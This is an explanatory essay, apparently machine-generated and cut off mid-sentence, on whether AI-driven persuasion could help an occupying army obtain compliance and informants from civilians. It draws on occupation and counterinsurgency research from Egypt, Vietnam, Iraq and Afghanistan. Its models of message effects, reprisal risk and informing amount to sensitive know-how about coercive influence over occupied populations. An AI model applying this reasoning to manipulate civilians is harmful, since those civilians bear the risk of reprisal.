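# Could AI-driven persuasion make population control during military occupation effective?

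## What an occupier needs from civilians

Military occupation is the effective control of territory by a foreign army without the sovereign's consent. Civilians usually far outnumber the occupying soldiers. The army needs most of them to obey its rules and stay away from any armed resistance, and it benefits considerably if a few will identify the fighters. Armies have pursued these goals through force, proclamations, leaflets, radio broadcasts and meetings with village elders. AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated messages or conversations to change people's opinions or actions. It would let an occupier produce almost any number of messages and tailor each one to its recipient.

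Whether AI-driven persuasion would make an occupied population easier to govern depends more on civilians than on software, and some writing on the subject does not address this. *Weaponising the mind* (Dawson, Khan and Nartey, 2025) lists monitoring public sentiment in occupied areas among the military uses of AI, but gives no evidence that the monitoring changes what people there do. What AI could add depends on what the occupier wants people to do and how much of that it can already get without any message.

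### Control and messaging

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army occupies only the territory where it has actually established its authority and can exercise it. *Occupation*, a legal summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses this test. The Geneva Conventions also cover an occupation that meets no armed resistance, according to the ICRC's *Occupation and international humanitarian law*. The same body of law imposes duties on the occupier and treats occupation as temporary.

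Population control here means the measures an occupier uses to govern civilians' movement, communication and conduct. Many of them are physical. Checkpoints and curfews limit where people can be and when. Identity papers help soldiers tell residents from strangers, and Shrout, a US Army officer, examined census-taking with biometric records as a measure of this kind. Rationing ties food to registration, so a family feeding a guerrilla has to do so from its own share. Resettlement moves whole villages away from the fighters who depend on them. None of these physical measures requires civilians to change their minds, because they restrict the occupier's supporters and opponents alike.

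Messaging works on what people know, expect and believe. Psychological operations (PSYOP) are military messaging meant to change what a foreign audience believes or does. The US military called them military information support operations (MISO) from 2010 until December 2025, when the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the old name. That memorandum defines PSYOP as influencing emotions, motives and reasoning, and "ultimately" behaviour, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from the first three to the last.

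In practice, the physical measures and the messages overlap. A curfew works only if people know the hours, so the occupier has to announce them, often by leaflet. But if a town stays indoors after a leaflet drop, it is probably mainly because of the patrols enforcing the curfew. A study that counted only leaflets and empty streets would attribute the compliance to the leaflets.

Counterinsurgency is a government's or occupier's effort to defeat an armed resistance that lives among civilians. US joint doctrine, which Joint Force Quarterly's *Joint Publications 3-24, Counterinsurgency* (2019) summarizes, adds that the effort should address the insurgency's "root causes". This is difficult for an occupier because the occupation itself may be the root cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Counterinsurgency Operations* (2009) includes resistance against an outside actor among the common aims of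 insurgents, and holds that popular support typically decides whether they succeed. American doctrine also tends to assume that foreign troops have come to help a local government. An occupier may have no such partner, or only one that it created, so evidence from counterinsurgency applies less well to occupation.

### Five outcomes

Occupiers want several things from civilians, and these differ greatly in what they ask of the person. In rough order of difficulty:

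1. Compliance: people obey the occupier's rules, whatever they think of the occupier. They show their papers and stay in after dark.
2. No help to the resistance: people withhold food, shelter, money and warnings from the fighters. Much of this happens behind closed doors, where a patrol cannot check.
3. Informing: people give the occupier information about its enemy. One such report is a tip. The informer has to know something, choose to pass it on, and live with the risk that the fighters find out.
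4. Service in the occupier's institutions: people work as its clerks, police officers or mayors, openly and every day.
5. Acceptance: people regard the occupier's rule as rightful, or at least as better than what would replace it, and would go along with it if the soldiers were elsewhere.

The order is not strict. A clerk may take the occupier's wages to feed a family and never say a word about the neighbours.

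An occupier can get civilians to obey even if they don't accept its rule, because soldiers can see and punish disobedience, but nobody can order a person to believe a government is rightful. The U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014), a field manual shared with the Marine Corps, starts from the premise that governments control most populations through a mixture of consent and coercion. In that account, legitimacy makes governing easier. People follow a legitimate authority's rules with little prodding, whereas an illegitimate one has only coercion, "which can be resource intensive". According to the manual, a government can also use coercion without losing people's consent if they think it justified by their own norms. A foreign army will often find it harder to justify coercion in this way than a local police force would.

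An occupier can manage for decades without acceptance, as Britain did in Egypt, one of the cases in *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004). Britain invaded in 1882 with about 30,000 troops, later kept fewer than 10,000, and governed through Egyptian officials. It stayed for 72 years, and for much of that time it had a working administration while facing a growing nationalist movement that wanted it gone.

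Here, AI persuasion makes population control more "effective" if an occupier gets more of the five outcomes with it than without it, for the same troops, money and violence. Getting the same outcomes for less also counts. Calling it effective does not imply approval. Holding violence constant matters most, because an occupier that doubles its reprisals in the month it launches a chatbot may see more obedience even if the chatbot did nothing. Money also has to be held constant because the funds spent on messages could have paid for patrols or food.

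### How often occupations succeed

Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars to explain why some succeed. He counts an occupation as a success only if it secures the occupier's interests well after the troops have left, and by enough to justify the money spent, the lives lost and the opportunities given up. Calm during the occupation is not enough, so he classes Egypt as a failure.

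By that standard, seven of the 24 occupations succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed. Six of the successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War: Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan, the Ryukyu islands and Soviet-held North Korea. The seventh is the allied occupation of France after Napoleon. Occupations with more modest aims did no better. One of the seven that sought only security succeeded outright, compared with six of the seventeen that also tried to rebuild the country's politics and economy.

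Edelstein explains the pattern by three conditions: the population recognizes that it needs help, typically because war has wrecked the country; occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy; and the occupier can convince people that it will leave and hand power to an independent local government.

| Condition in Edelstein's cases | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population saw a need for help | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
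| Need for help ambiguous | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population saw no need for help | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared external threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Internal threat | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Promise to leave highly credible | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise of medium credibility | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Of the conditions that help an occupier, a shared threat has the most consistent record, but the occupier has the least control over it. In occupied Germany, the threat came from Soviet forces rather than American publicity. John McCloy, who governed the American zone, recalled that in Berlin, with those forces close by, "we could do no wrong", while further away people were apt to criticize.

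The promise to leave seems better suited to messaging, but the history is discouraging. By one count, Britain declared its intention to evacuate Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907, and it did not leave until 1954. Repeating such a promise gives people little reason to believe it, because an occupier in firm control loses little by breaking its word. According to Edelstein, conduct was more convincing in Italy during the Second World War. As the Allies fought their way north, they handed the south back to Italian administration, and Italians further north could see them doing it.

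Twenty-four cases provide only weak statistical evidence. Edelstein calls the codings "inherently subjective", though robust to disagreement over a few marginal cases, and acknowledges that the three conditions are partly effects of success as well as causes. The historian Niall Ferguson counts Egypt as a success because Britain kept its passage through the Suez Canal. All seven cases with a shared threat date from the same few years, so something else about those years could explain their outcomes. According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein's later book expands the set to 26 cases but retains the central difficulty that success takes a long and heavy commitment, while a long and heavy presence stirs up nationalism.

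Edelstein deliberately leaves out wartime conquests such as German-held France, because Germany meant to keep control of France rather than occupy it temporarily. Liberman's earlier study of such cases, *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), runs counter to Edelstein's conclusion. Liberman argued that resistance depends on the conqueror. Ruthless invaders, he held, can repress opposition and compel an industrial society to collaborate, and richer societies offer more to take. He was responding to the view, held by many scholars, that nationalism turns any modern conquest into a quagmire of strikes, sabotage and guerrilla war. His evidence comes from the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the French and Belgian seizure of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe.

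*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) gives the fullest criticism of Liberman's work. Liberman could study only countries that had been conquered, and a population that gives way easily in war may also give way easily afterwards. His sample includes France in 1940 but not Britain, which might have been much harder to hold. Brooks also doubts the Soviet case. Eastern Europe was mostly quiet, but it had a large Soviet garrison and received Soviet subsidies that one official report put at $17 billion a year as late as 1988. If the troops and subsidies kept it quiet, then control was expensive. Liberman also attributes the poor returns from two conquests, Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, to a lack of ruthlessness. That explanation is persuasive only if ruthlessness can be measured independently of how much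 the occupier extracted.

Even so, Liberman's main point survives. It doesn't really contradict Edelstein's, because the two measure success differently, and a regime can do well on Liberman's measure and badly on Edelstein's. Liberman asks what a conqueror can extract while its troops are there, leaving aside the cost of the war and of retaliation by other states. The conqueror needs miners to turn up and officials to keep the trains running, which takes compliance and some service. Edelstein asks what remains after the troops go home, which depends on something much closer to acceptance.

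This limits how much persuasion can add to either compliance or acceptance. A sufficiently brutal occupier already has most of the compliance it needs, and messages could at best make it easier to get. Acceptance seems to depend on threats, needs and kept promises, which messages can point to but cannot supply. Messages are most likely to matter between these two, where civilians decide out of the occupier's sight whether to feed a fighter or report one.

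### From message to act

Several things have to happen before a message leads a civilian to give a tip. The civilian has to receive the message and pay attention to it, which researchers call exposure. They have to believe it, and it has to change their view of what they should do. They then have to act on that view despite the danger. They also have to see other people informing, because a lone informer is easy to identify and kill.

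A persuasion campaign loses people at each step between hearing a message and acting on it, and these losses multiply. In an invented district of 100,000 adults, a campaign reaches 60 percent, half of those believe it, a fifth of the believers change their view, and one in ten of those acts, which produces 600 tips. A better message that doubles the share of believers who change their view would raise the total to 1,200. But if the resistance then shoots some informers and the share willing to act falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the district yields only 120 tips, even with the better message.

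Some outcomes need only part of the chain. To keep a curfew, a person needs only to hear of it and believe that the patrol will come. Becoming an informant requires nearly all of it. The occupier does not control every link. *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (Munoz 2012) reviewed a decade of American psychological operations and concluded that outside factors could determine whether audiences accepted a message. Some messages never worked, and others worked only for a while. The most notable shortcoming was the failure to counter Taliban propaganda about civilian casualties.

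Researchers measure movement along the chain in two units, standard deviations and percentage points. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread. Suppose villagers rate the occupier's police from 0 to 100, with an average of 40 and an SD of 20. A campaign that lifts the average to 44 has an effect of 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD. Percentage points are plainer for things people either do or don't do. If the share of adults who report a roadside bomb rises from 2 to 3 percent, that is a rise of one percentage point, or 100 more people among 10,000 adults. It is also a 50 percent increase, which sounds much larger. No formula converts a change in views into a change in behavior, because reporting a bomb is dangerous and people who think better of the police may still not do it.

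## Why civilians obey, inform or resist

Political scientists have two main accounts of how civilians choose between obeying, informing and resisting. In the first, people help the side that controls their area because it can protect and punish them. In the second, people weigh what each side provides against the harm it does, and share information accordingly. Persuasive messages would have little influence on these choices under the first account and rather more under the second.

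### Collaboration follows control

Civilians in a guerrilla war mostly help whichever side controls the place where they live, according to *A Theory of Irregular War I* (Kalyvas, 2006). Kalyvas calls this help collaboration, which includes feeding soldiers and paying taxes to that side as well as informing. He distinguishes it from what people privately prefer, because war makes the two differ. In one account he quotes, a farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could sit through a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. Both sides could therefore give accurate counts of villagers' behaviour. The local communists would report that 90 percent of villagers actively supported them, and the government's village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all for anti-communist candidates.

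An army that holds a village can punish disobedience and keep the other side's gunmen out, which makes helping the army less dangerous. In occupied Ukraine, the occasional German patrol gave villagers no protection against Soviet partisans, and some villages had not yet seen a German soldier when they had to choose whom to help. Control also lets an army register residents, watch strangers and deliver benefits. People also take control as a sign of who is likely to win. Kalyvas reports that by 1944 between 10 and 20 percent of the Soviet partisans had previously collaborated with the Germans.

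His most telling case comes from South Vietnam, where the government forced peasants out of guerrilla areas and into camps. Many resented this so much that they became communist sympathizers, yet the camps never became a security problem, and most of the refugees tended to cooperate with the authorities.

Causation could also run the other way, with armies gaining control where people already favour them. Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other. He argues that prewar loyalties help decide who controls which areas at the start, and that control then matters more as the war goes on and survival outweighs other concerns. Much of his evidence for this is a large collection of episodes from many wars, which he calls anecdotal. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, still treat his theory as one of the two most influential contributions to their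 field.

If Kalyvas is right, a message can help an occupier mainly by changing what people expect. A British military attaché saw this in southern Greece in February 1949, when government troops moved into areas that communist guerrillas had held. The civilians were surly and suspicious for a few days, but began to supply intelligence once they realized that the troops had come to stay. Edelstein, however, finds that occupations do better when people believe the occupier will leave. An occupier therefore has to convince the same villagers that it will stay long enough to protect informers and that it will eventually go. A chatbot could make either promise fluently, but each promise would make the other less believable.

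### Trading information for services

The second account treats information as the thing an army lacks. In Iraq, American forces could win almost any fight they could find, and some residents knew where the fighters were. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built a model of the bargain that follows. The government decides how much to spend on services and on military effort, while the rebels decide how much violence to attempt. The community moves last, because talking needs no preparation. It shares information if

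n < g + v

where n is how strongly local norms favour the rebels, g is the value of the services that come with government control, and v is the harm that people suffer from rebel violence when the rebels are in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is 10, g is 6 and v is 3. Services and harm add up to 9, so the community stays silent. If the government improves the water supply and g rises to 8, the total is 11 and people talk. They would also talk if the rebels became more destructive and v rose to 5.

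In this model, the government needs both information and military effort to win territory, since a tip about a bomb doesn't help if nobody comes to remove it. The chance that the government gains control equals the information shared multiplied by a factor that depends on military effort, and that factor is zero when there is no effort.

The government does not need to care about the residents either. It provides services because it wants tips, an assumption that Berman and colleagues suggest may fit an occupying power particularly well. In the basic model, people receive the services only if the government ends up in control. American practice in Afghanistan was fairly similar. Of 210 officers and officials who could approve small military aid projects there, 61 percent said they would halt a project if local people increased their support for anti-government groups.

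Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and 2008, using data on $2.9 billion of American spending on small-scale reconstruction. Most of it came from a fund that let military commanders pay for local projects. Districts that received more money generally had more violence, because commanders spent most where the violence was worst, as the model predicts. After accounting for this, they found that the spending reduced attacks, with a larger effect for smaller projects and for money spent from 2007 onwards.

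That result supports the model only indirectly, since it concerns attacks, not tips. The timing is also consistent with Kalyvas's argument about control. American troop numbers rose in 2007, and if services began to work because more soldiers were protecting the people who used them, control accounts for part of the effect. The model allows for this, because in the model military effort and services each make the other more useful.

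Persuasion could act on three things here: the norms that favour the rebels, people's attention to services, and their awareness of the harm that rebels do. The last two depend on services and harm that people can check for themselves, so norms look like the better target for an AI system that can talk to each resident at length. However, norms may also be the hardest to change when the persuader is a foreign army.

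### When informing is worth the risk

Berman and colleagues assume that people can share information anonymously. Kalyvas doubts that they can, at least in a village. In one of the Greek villages he studied, the Germans brought a hooded informer to the square to point out members of the resistance, and so many people recognized him that he had to take the hood off.

Kalyvas therefore builds his own model around reprisal. A villager denounces a neighbour if x ≥ q × y, where x is the satisfaction of being rid of the neighbour, q is the chance that the neighbour's family retaliates by denouncing the villager to the other side, and y is the harm of being killed as a result. In his simulation x is 33 and y is 100, so the villager denounces only if the chance of retaliation is at most about one in three. Where one side dominates, its supporters can denounce people fairly safely. Where the two sides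 are equally strong, each can punish the other's informers but can't protect its own. Kalyvas predicts that people in such places will help both sides and denounce almost nobody.

The same reasoning covers informing for any motive, including money, revenge or a wish for quiet. A person informs if

B > q × C

where B is the expected benefit, q the chance of reprisal and C its cost. This makes it possible to compare a persuasive message with better protection.

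In an invented district, 1,000 adults know something useful. The harm from a reprisal is set at 100, and the benefit people see in informing is spread evenly from 0 to 25. If the chance of reprisal is 20 percent, the expected harm is 20, and only the 200 people who see a benefit above 20 will inform. A message that adds one point to everybody's benefit, about 0.14 SD in this example, raises the number to 240. Halving the risk instead lowers the expected harm to 10 and raises the number to 600. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a district where the army is firmly in charge and the risk is only 2 percent.

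| Invented district | Expected cost of reprisal | Informers at the start | After the message | After halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, 20 percent risk | 20 | 200 | 240 | 600 |
| Firmly held, 2 percent risk | 2 | 920 | 960 | 960 |

The totals depend on the invented spread of benefits, but the comparison between the two methods holds more generally. Halving the risk lowers the benefit needed to inform by half of q × C, so a message does better only if it adds more than that to the benefit. This means adding more than 10 points in the contested district and more than 1 point in the firmly held one. Messages are therefore most likely to outperform protection where informers are already safe. Those places also have the fewest fighters left to report, and Kalyvas expects most denunciations there to be false.

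Nobody in a real village knows q. People guess it from rumours and killings, and their guesses can be badly wrong. A historian who worked through British police archives found that very few of the people whom the Irish Republican Army punished as informers between 1916 and 1923 had actually informed. British intelligence had noticed this by 1921, but still judged the campaign highly effective at silencing people. Killing someone who never informed can still frighten potential informers, as long as neighbours assume that the victim must have done something.

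An occupier might try to reduce the perceived risk of informing, for instance by assuring people that a reporting line is anonymous. If this is true, the message is useful because people cannot use protection they don't know about. A false assurance works only until the resistance finds the first few callers. An occupier could also try to replace tips with AI surveillance, which would not depend on villagers deciding to inform.

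### What made Afghans report

Armies classify their records of informants, so direct evidence on tips is rare. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) uses declassified military records to study Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The records include 97,006 intelligence reports from hotline calls, regular sources and one-off conversations with soldiers. An average district, with about 63,700 people, produced roughly one tip every two weeks.

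Wright and colleagues examined whether tips rose in the week after insurgents killed or injured civilians while attacking soldiers. They compared each district with itself over time, removed changes that affected the whole country in a given week, and adjusted for the previous four weeks of fighting. They argue that, after these adjustments, it is close to chance which of two similar attacks harms civilians.

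Tips rose slightly. An increase of one standard deviation in such incidents, or about one more every three weeks in an average district, raised tips by 0.03 standard deviations, to 12 percent above the usual weekly number. The underlying estimate implies one extra tip in the following week for every five or six incidents.

The tips were useful to the army, which cleared more roadside bombs, found more weapons and detained more insurgents in the week after receiving them. Wright and colleagues estimate that troops cleared about one more roadside bomb for every 12 tips about bombs, but their published coefficient of 0.041 bombs per tip is equivalent to about one for every 24. Each bomb found could save several lives. The study also links harm, informing and military results in a single dataset.

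Wright and colleagues found no discernible link between tips and civilian casualties from mortars and rockets, which civilians often cannot trace to whoever fired them. If civilians punish only those they can blame, a credible account of who fired could produce tips that the attack alone would not. But Munoz, who reviewed American operations in Afghanistan, identified the contest over blame for civilian casualties as the most notable failure. Radio broadcasts in Garmser, a district in southern Afghanistan, are a more direct test of whether messages can bring in reports.

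The largest gap in the study is the lack of detailed records of civilians harmed by coalition and government forces. Wright and colleagues tried for several years to obtain these records and never succeeded. Without them, the study cannot show how an occupier's own violence affects informing, which is what an occupier most needs to know.

Wright and colleagues partly checked their main result against a survey of 86,524 Afghans in 2013 and 2014. About 45 percent said they would be very likely to report a roadside bomb. Other things being equal, people who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say this, and people who thought the same of the insurgents were 11 points more likely. Leaving out either opinion barely changed the estimate for the other, which suggests that the missing records did not badly distort the main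 result.

Most people never learn where a bomb is, so 45 percent of a district can't be expected to phone in. But more than 60,000 people produced only one tip a fortnight, so a favourable survey answer may do little to help a patrol.

### Whose harm people forgive

Civilians do not judge foreign soldiers and local fighters by the same standard. For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) surveyed men in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces, the heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Asking them outright which side they supported would have been dangerous and probably useless, so the interviewers asked whether they approved of a policy such as prison reform. They told one randomly chosen group that the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) backed the policy, told another that the Taliban did, and named no backer to a third.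 The difference in approval between men who heard the Taliban named and men who heard no backer measures support for the Taliban without requiring anyone to declare a side.

Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men whom the Taliban had harmed did not support ISAF more, and their support for the Taliban fell only modestly. *Support for Combattants*, a 2011 working paper from the same study, reports that 37 percent of the 2,754 men said ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year, while 33 percent said the Taliban had. In its own data, ISAF attributed 89 percent of incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban. The survey and ISAF's data differ partly because the survey also counted damage to property. Villagers may also have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs, reasoning that the Taliban planted them because ISAF was there.

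If people judge an outsider's violence more harshly than violence by their own side, an occupier could correctly tell them who planted a bomb and still fail to shift the blame. The pattern that Lyall and colleagues found fits this explanation, although they did not assign harm at random and interviewed only men, in districts that the Taliban mostly controlled or contested.

This result can be consistent with the rise in tips that Wright and colleagues found after insurgents hurt civilians. It concerns the average opinion of men in five hostile provinces, while the rise in tips was a few extra reports across the whole country. Tips need to come from only a handful of people, who can go on disliking ISAF and still report a bomb on the road their children use.

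Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014), in *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban*, describe suggestive evidence that small, targeted assistance to people ISAF had harmed reversed much, but not all, of the loss of support. A typical payment was around $2,500.

Aid that isn't given as compensation has had less consistent results. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) randomly assigned 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar to be offered vocational training, cash, both or neither. Training alone modestly improved their livelihoods but hardly changed whom they supported. Cash alone briefly raised support for the government, but recipients soon became slightly more sympathetic to the Taliban than they had been before. Training followed by cash raised support for the government for at least eight months, even though it left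 recipients no better off.

The combination worked without making people richer, which should not have happened if they had simply been selling their loyalty. Lyall and colleagues conclude that aid changes attitudes by showing that a government is competent and determined. That makes aid a message that is expensive to fake. Words alone might do less, because a government can claim to be competent when it isn't. However, the trial measured support and does not show whether anyone in Kandahar informed or stopped feeding fighters.

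### Coercion, deals and firepower

Jacqueline Hazelton, a scholar of military strategy, argues that popular feeling hardly affects who wins a counterinsurgency campaign. *The "Hearts and Minds" Fallacy* (2017) re-examines Malaya, Dhofar in Oman, and El Salvador, three campaigns that admirers of good-governance counterinsurgency hold up as models. Hazelton argues that in each, the government won by making deals with rival elites and by using force, including against civilians, to cut the insurgents off from supplies, and that reforms to win over the public played little part.

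All three cases are government victories, which limits what they can prove. If governments that lost also coerced civilians and bargained with elites, the method would look much less reliable. But even if coercion often fails, showing that these three governments won without first winning popular support would count against the claim that such support is required.

The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found that force had the opposite effect in Vietnam. American planners used a computer to score each hamlet's security on a continuous scale and round the score to a grade, which influenced where the air force bombed. Rounding alone could therefore expose one hamlet to more bombing than another with almost the same score. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018) compares such hamlets and finds that bombing increased the communists' military and political activity, weakened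 local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic life.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets near the boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other put more emphasis on working with villagers. The Army's approach appears to have led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker evidence than their first, since the two sides of the boundary may have differed in other ways.

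Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether force increases the army's control over civilians. Forcing villagers to move behind a guarded fence puts them where the army can watch them and the guerrillas cannot reach them. Bombing a hamlet from the air kills people but puts no soldiers on the ground. Survivors cannot make themselves safe by obeying, because the bombs also hit people who obey, and the insurgents may offer the only protection available. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that such violence, which targets people by group rather than for what they have done, is often counterproductive. Armies use it anyway because it takes far fewer resources than finding out who did what.

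Researchers still disagree about whether civilians' views affect the outcome. The Vietnamese comparison suggests that treating villagers better reduced attacks, whereas Hazelton holds that popular interests matter little. They may differ partly because they measured different things. Fewer attacks in a hamlet help the soldiers stationed there, but the United States and its ally lost the war in both of the areas compared. Similarly, tips in Afghanistan helped to clear bombs and capture insurgents for years, but the Taliban still won.

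Deals with elites raise a separate difficulty for mass persuasion. In late spring 2006, local leaders in Anbar, a province in western Iraq, decided to share information with American and Iraqi forces. Violence rose briefly that summer, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low. Berman and colleagues cite Anbar as a case of information changing a war, but it fits Hazelton's argument about elites equally well. On either reading, a few leaders made the decisive choice. An occupier in such a place would gain more by bargaining with a few dozen sheikhs, who will want money, weapons or office, than by sending a million well-written messages to everyone else.

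## What wartime messages have achieved

Between 2001 and 2010, American forces in Afghanistan tried almost every kind of message an occupier might want to send, using leaflets, paid radio time, billboards, a newspaper and meetings with village elders. In a review for RAND, an American research organization, Munoz sorted these messages into nine themes and judged how well each had worked on Afghan audiences.

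### Nine themes in Afghanistan

| Theme of the messages | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The war on terror justifies American intervention | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Coalition forces bring peace and progress | Effective | Mixed |
| Al-Qaeda and the Taliban are enemies of the Afghan people | Mixed | Mixed |
| Rewards for the capture of their leaders | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Rewards for weapons handed in | Mixed | Mixed |
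| Afghans should help to eliminate roadside bombs | Mixed | Mixed |
| American forces are technologically superior | Effective | Mixed |
| The Afghan government and its forces bring peace and progress | Mixed | Mixed |
| Democracy benefits Afghanistan, and everyone should vote | Effective | Mixed |

No theme did better in the later years than in the earlier ones, and after 2005 RAND rated none of them effective.

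These are the judgements of one analyst, Munoz, who calls them tentative. The military kept no central record of what it had sent and had no system for testing whether a leaflet worked on its intended readers. Munoz relied on unit briefings, press reports, opinion polls and interviews with officers, Pashtun elders and former Taliban. Most of the polls covered the whole country, although the insurgency depended on rural Pashtuns in the south and east. Eyewitnesses also disagreed. An American reporter saw villagers at an army clinic watch a film about the 11 September 2001 attacks, and most could make no sense of the burning skyscrapers. An infantry captain wrote that a similar film interested Afghans more than anything else they saw and made them more supportive of American forces.

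The decline in the ratings is easier to believe, because it agrees with the polls. The share of Afghans who rated American work in Afghanistan excellent or good fell from 68 percent in 2005 to 32 percent in 2009, while the messages changed much less. Afghans voted in record numbers in the 2004 presidential election, and the American campaign to encourage them looked like a great success. In 2009 election officials put turnout in the southern province of Helmand below 10 percent, and afterwards President Karzai and foreign observers blamed each other for fraud. RAND attributes the falling appeal of the election messages mostly to corruption and the government's failure to provide security and services, and much less to what the messages said. The effect of better messages is harder to estimate, since no district received better leaflets while everything else stayed the same.

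Rewards offered for enemy leaders failed outright. The United States promised $25 million for information leading to Osama bin Laden and printed the offer on leaflets and matchbooks, but got nothing usable from it. Probably nobody who saw the offer knew where he was, and according to RAND, people living on two dollars a day or less could hardly picture such a sum. Informants were supposed to contact the nearest American embassy or consulate, and most local coalition officials had no instructions for handling anyone who came forward.

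Munoz also criticizes the matchbook for not saying how the Americans would protect an informant, but one of his own captions describes text inside the cover that promised anonymity and possible relocation abroad. If the caption is right, the failure is more discouraging, because the Americans offered an enormous benefit and told people that the risk of reprisal was small, and still nobody gave them a useful lead.

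Smaller rewards for weapons had more success, at least in eastern Afghanistan. The command that ran the programme there reported more than 560 tips in three months of early 2010, of which 99 led to weapons caches and 18 to the capture of important insurgents. RAND found nothing as good for other regions or years. Villagers may find it easier to report a cache because they can do so without naming a neighbour.

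The appeals for help against roadside bombs are more informative, because RAND judged the message credible and well suited to its audience, yet rated the results only mixed. People in some places volunteered vital information, while people elsewhere were too afraid of the Taliban to come forward. Since the message was the same, the difference probably came from how much protection people thought they had.

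According to RAND, face-to-face communication had the biggest successes. Typically, a patrol leader stopped in a village and talked to the man residents presented as their elder. In hostile areas, this man was often not the real leader, who had good reason to avoid Americans. Soldiers spoiled some of these meetings by immediately asking in front of everyone where the Taliban were. An honest answer could have got the elder killed, but a frustrated officer might take his silence for sympathy with the enemy. After several visits and an exchange of gifts, villagers might discreetly pass on the same information, and they then expected the soldiers to protect them.

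An AI system could hold a patient conversation with every villager at once, in private and in the right dialect, but this would reproduce only part of what made these meetings work. The officer could get a well dug or bring troops to the village, and residents could judge him by whether he did. Someone else would have to carry out whatever a chatbot promised. The evidence that face-to-face contact works is also fairly weak, since much of it comes from the officers who held the meetings.

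### The radio station at Garmser

Garmser, a district in Helmand, provides a much clearer test. In 2010 American troops moved into a Taliban-held part of the district and built an outpost near a bazaar. On 1 September they began broadcasting from a portable station known as a "radio in a box". It carried local news and messages coordinated with community leaders that warned of roadside bombs and urged people to cooperate with the security forces. Almost every household in Helmand owned a radio, and few other signals reached the area.

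Sonin and Wright (2021), in *Information Operations Increase Civilian Security Cooperation*, divided the area into a grid and kept the 74 squares that contained villages. An officer who had served there confirmed that the station's signal reached about 17.5 km. They counted the tips and bombs that civilians handed in for roughly 180 days before and after the station opened, and compared the change inside the signal's range with the change outside it. Like the comparison by Wright and colleagues, this removes the effects of fixed differences between places and of changes that affected the whole area at once.

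Tips and handed-in bombs rose by 0.16 standard deviations more inside the range than outside it. That is one extra tip or handed-in bomb per square about every 70 days, while the average square in the study produced only one about every 150 days. Bomb clearances, net of bombs that exploded, rose by 0.23 standard deviations more inside the range.

Sonin and Wright could compare tips and clearances before and after the signal reached the surrounding area, because the outpost's first mast was so short that the signal hardly got past the walls. The troops replaced it with a taller one at the end of October. Tips and clearances did not detectably rise in the two months before the replacement, but both rose afterwards. The soldiers were there throughout, so their arrival alone does not explain the timing. There was also no rise in squares up to 10 km beyond the signal's limit, and the results held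 after Sonin and Wright adjusted for nearby patrol stations, fighting, arrests and 293 aid projects.

The radio's effect is still hard to separate from the garrison's, because the mast stood at the outpost and the villages that could hear the station were also the closest to the soldiers. People there could more easily turn in a bomb, and after two months of patrols they may have felt safer doing so even without the radio. Adjusting for patrol stations reduces this problem but can't remove it, because confidence in the soldiers could have grown around the time the taller mast went up.

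The estimate for bombs also looks too high. Sonin and Wright calculate that each extra tip prompted by the radio went with roughly four extra bomb clearances. In the national records that Wright and colleagues studied, at least 12 tips went with each extra bomb cleared, so the Garmser figure is about 50 times higher. Sonin and Wright advise caution about the size of their estimate because the broadcasts may have encouraged kinds of help that the records missed. The troops may also have been searching harder near their base. The estimate's margin of error runs from barely above zero to almost eight clearances per tip.

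Sonin and Wright call Garmser a hard case because the Taliban had controlled the area and many residents distrusted the coalition. But reporting roadside bombs was a fairly easy request, since even a farmer who detested the Americans had reason to want them removed. The same farmer would be less willing to name a cousin who hides rifles, and the study has no evidence on requests of that kind.

One district also can't represent a whole country, let alone other occupations. A nationwide NATO survey offers some wider support. People who had come across messages about roadside bombs in the previous six months were about 10 percent more likely to say they would report a bomb. However, people who remember such messages may be more cooperative to begin with.

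### How much slant listeners will accept

Villagers in Garmser knew who ran the station and presumably expected it to favour the government. Sonin and Wright use a model to explain why the villagers might listen anyway. In the model, there is also a limit to how far a known propagandist can distort the truth.

Listeners in the model don't know whether the government is "friendly", which here means willing and able to remove threats to civilians. The symbols are:

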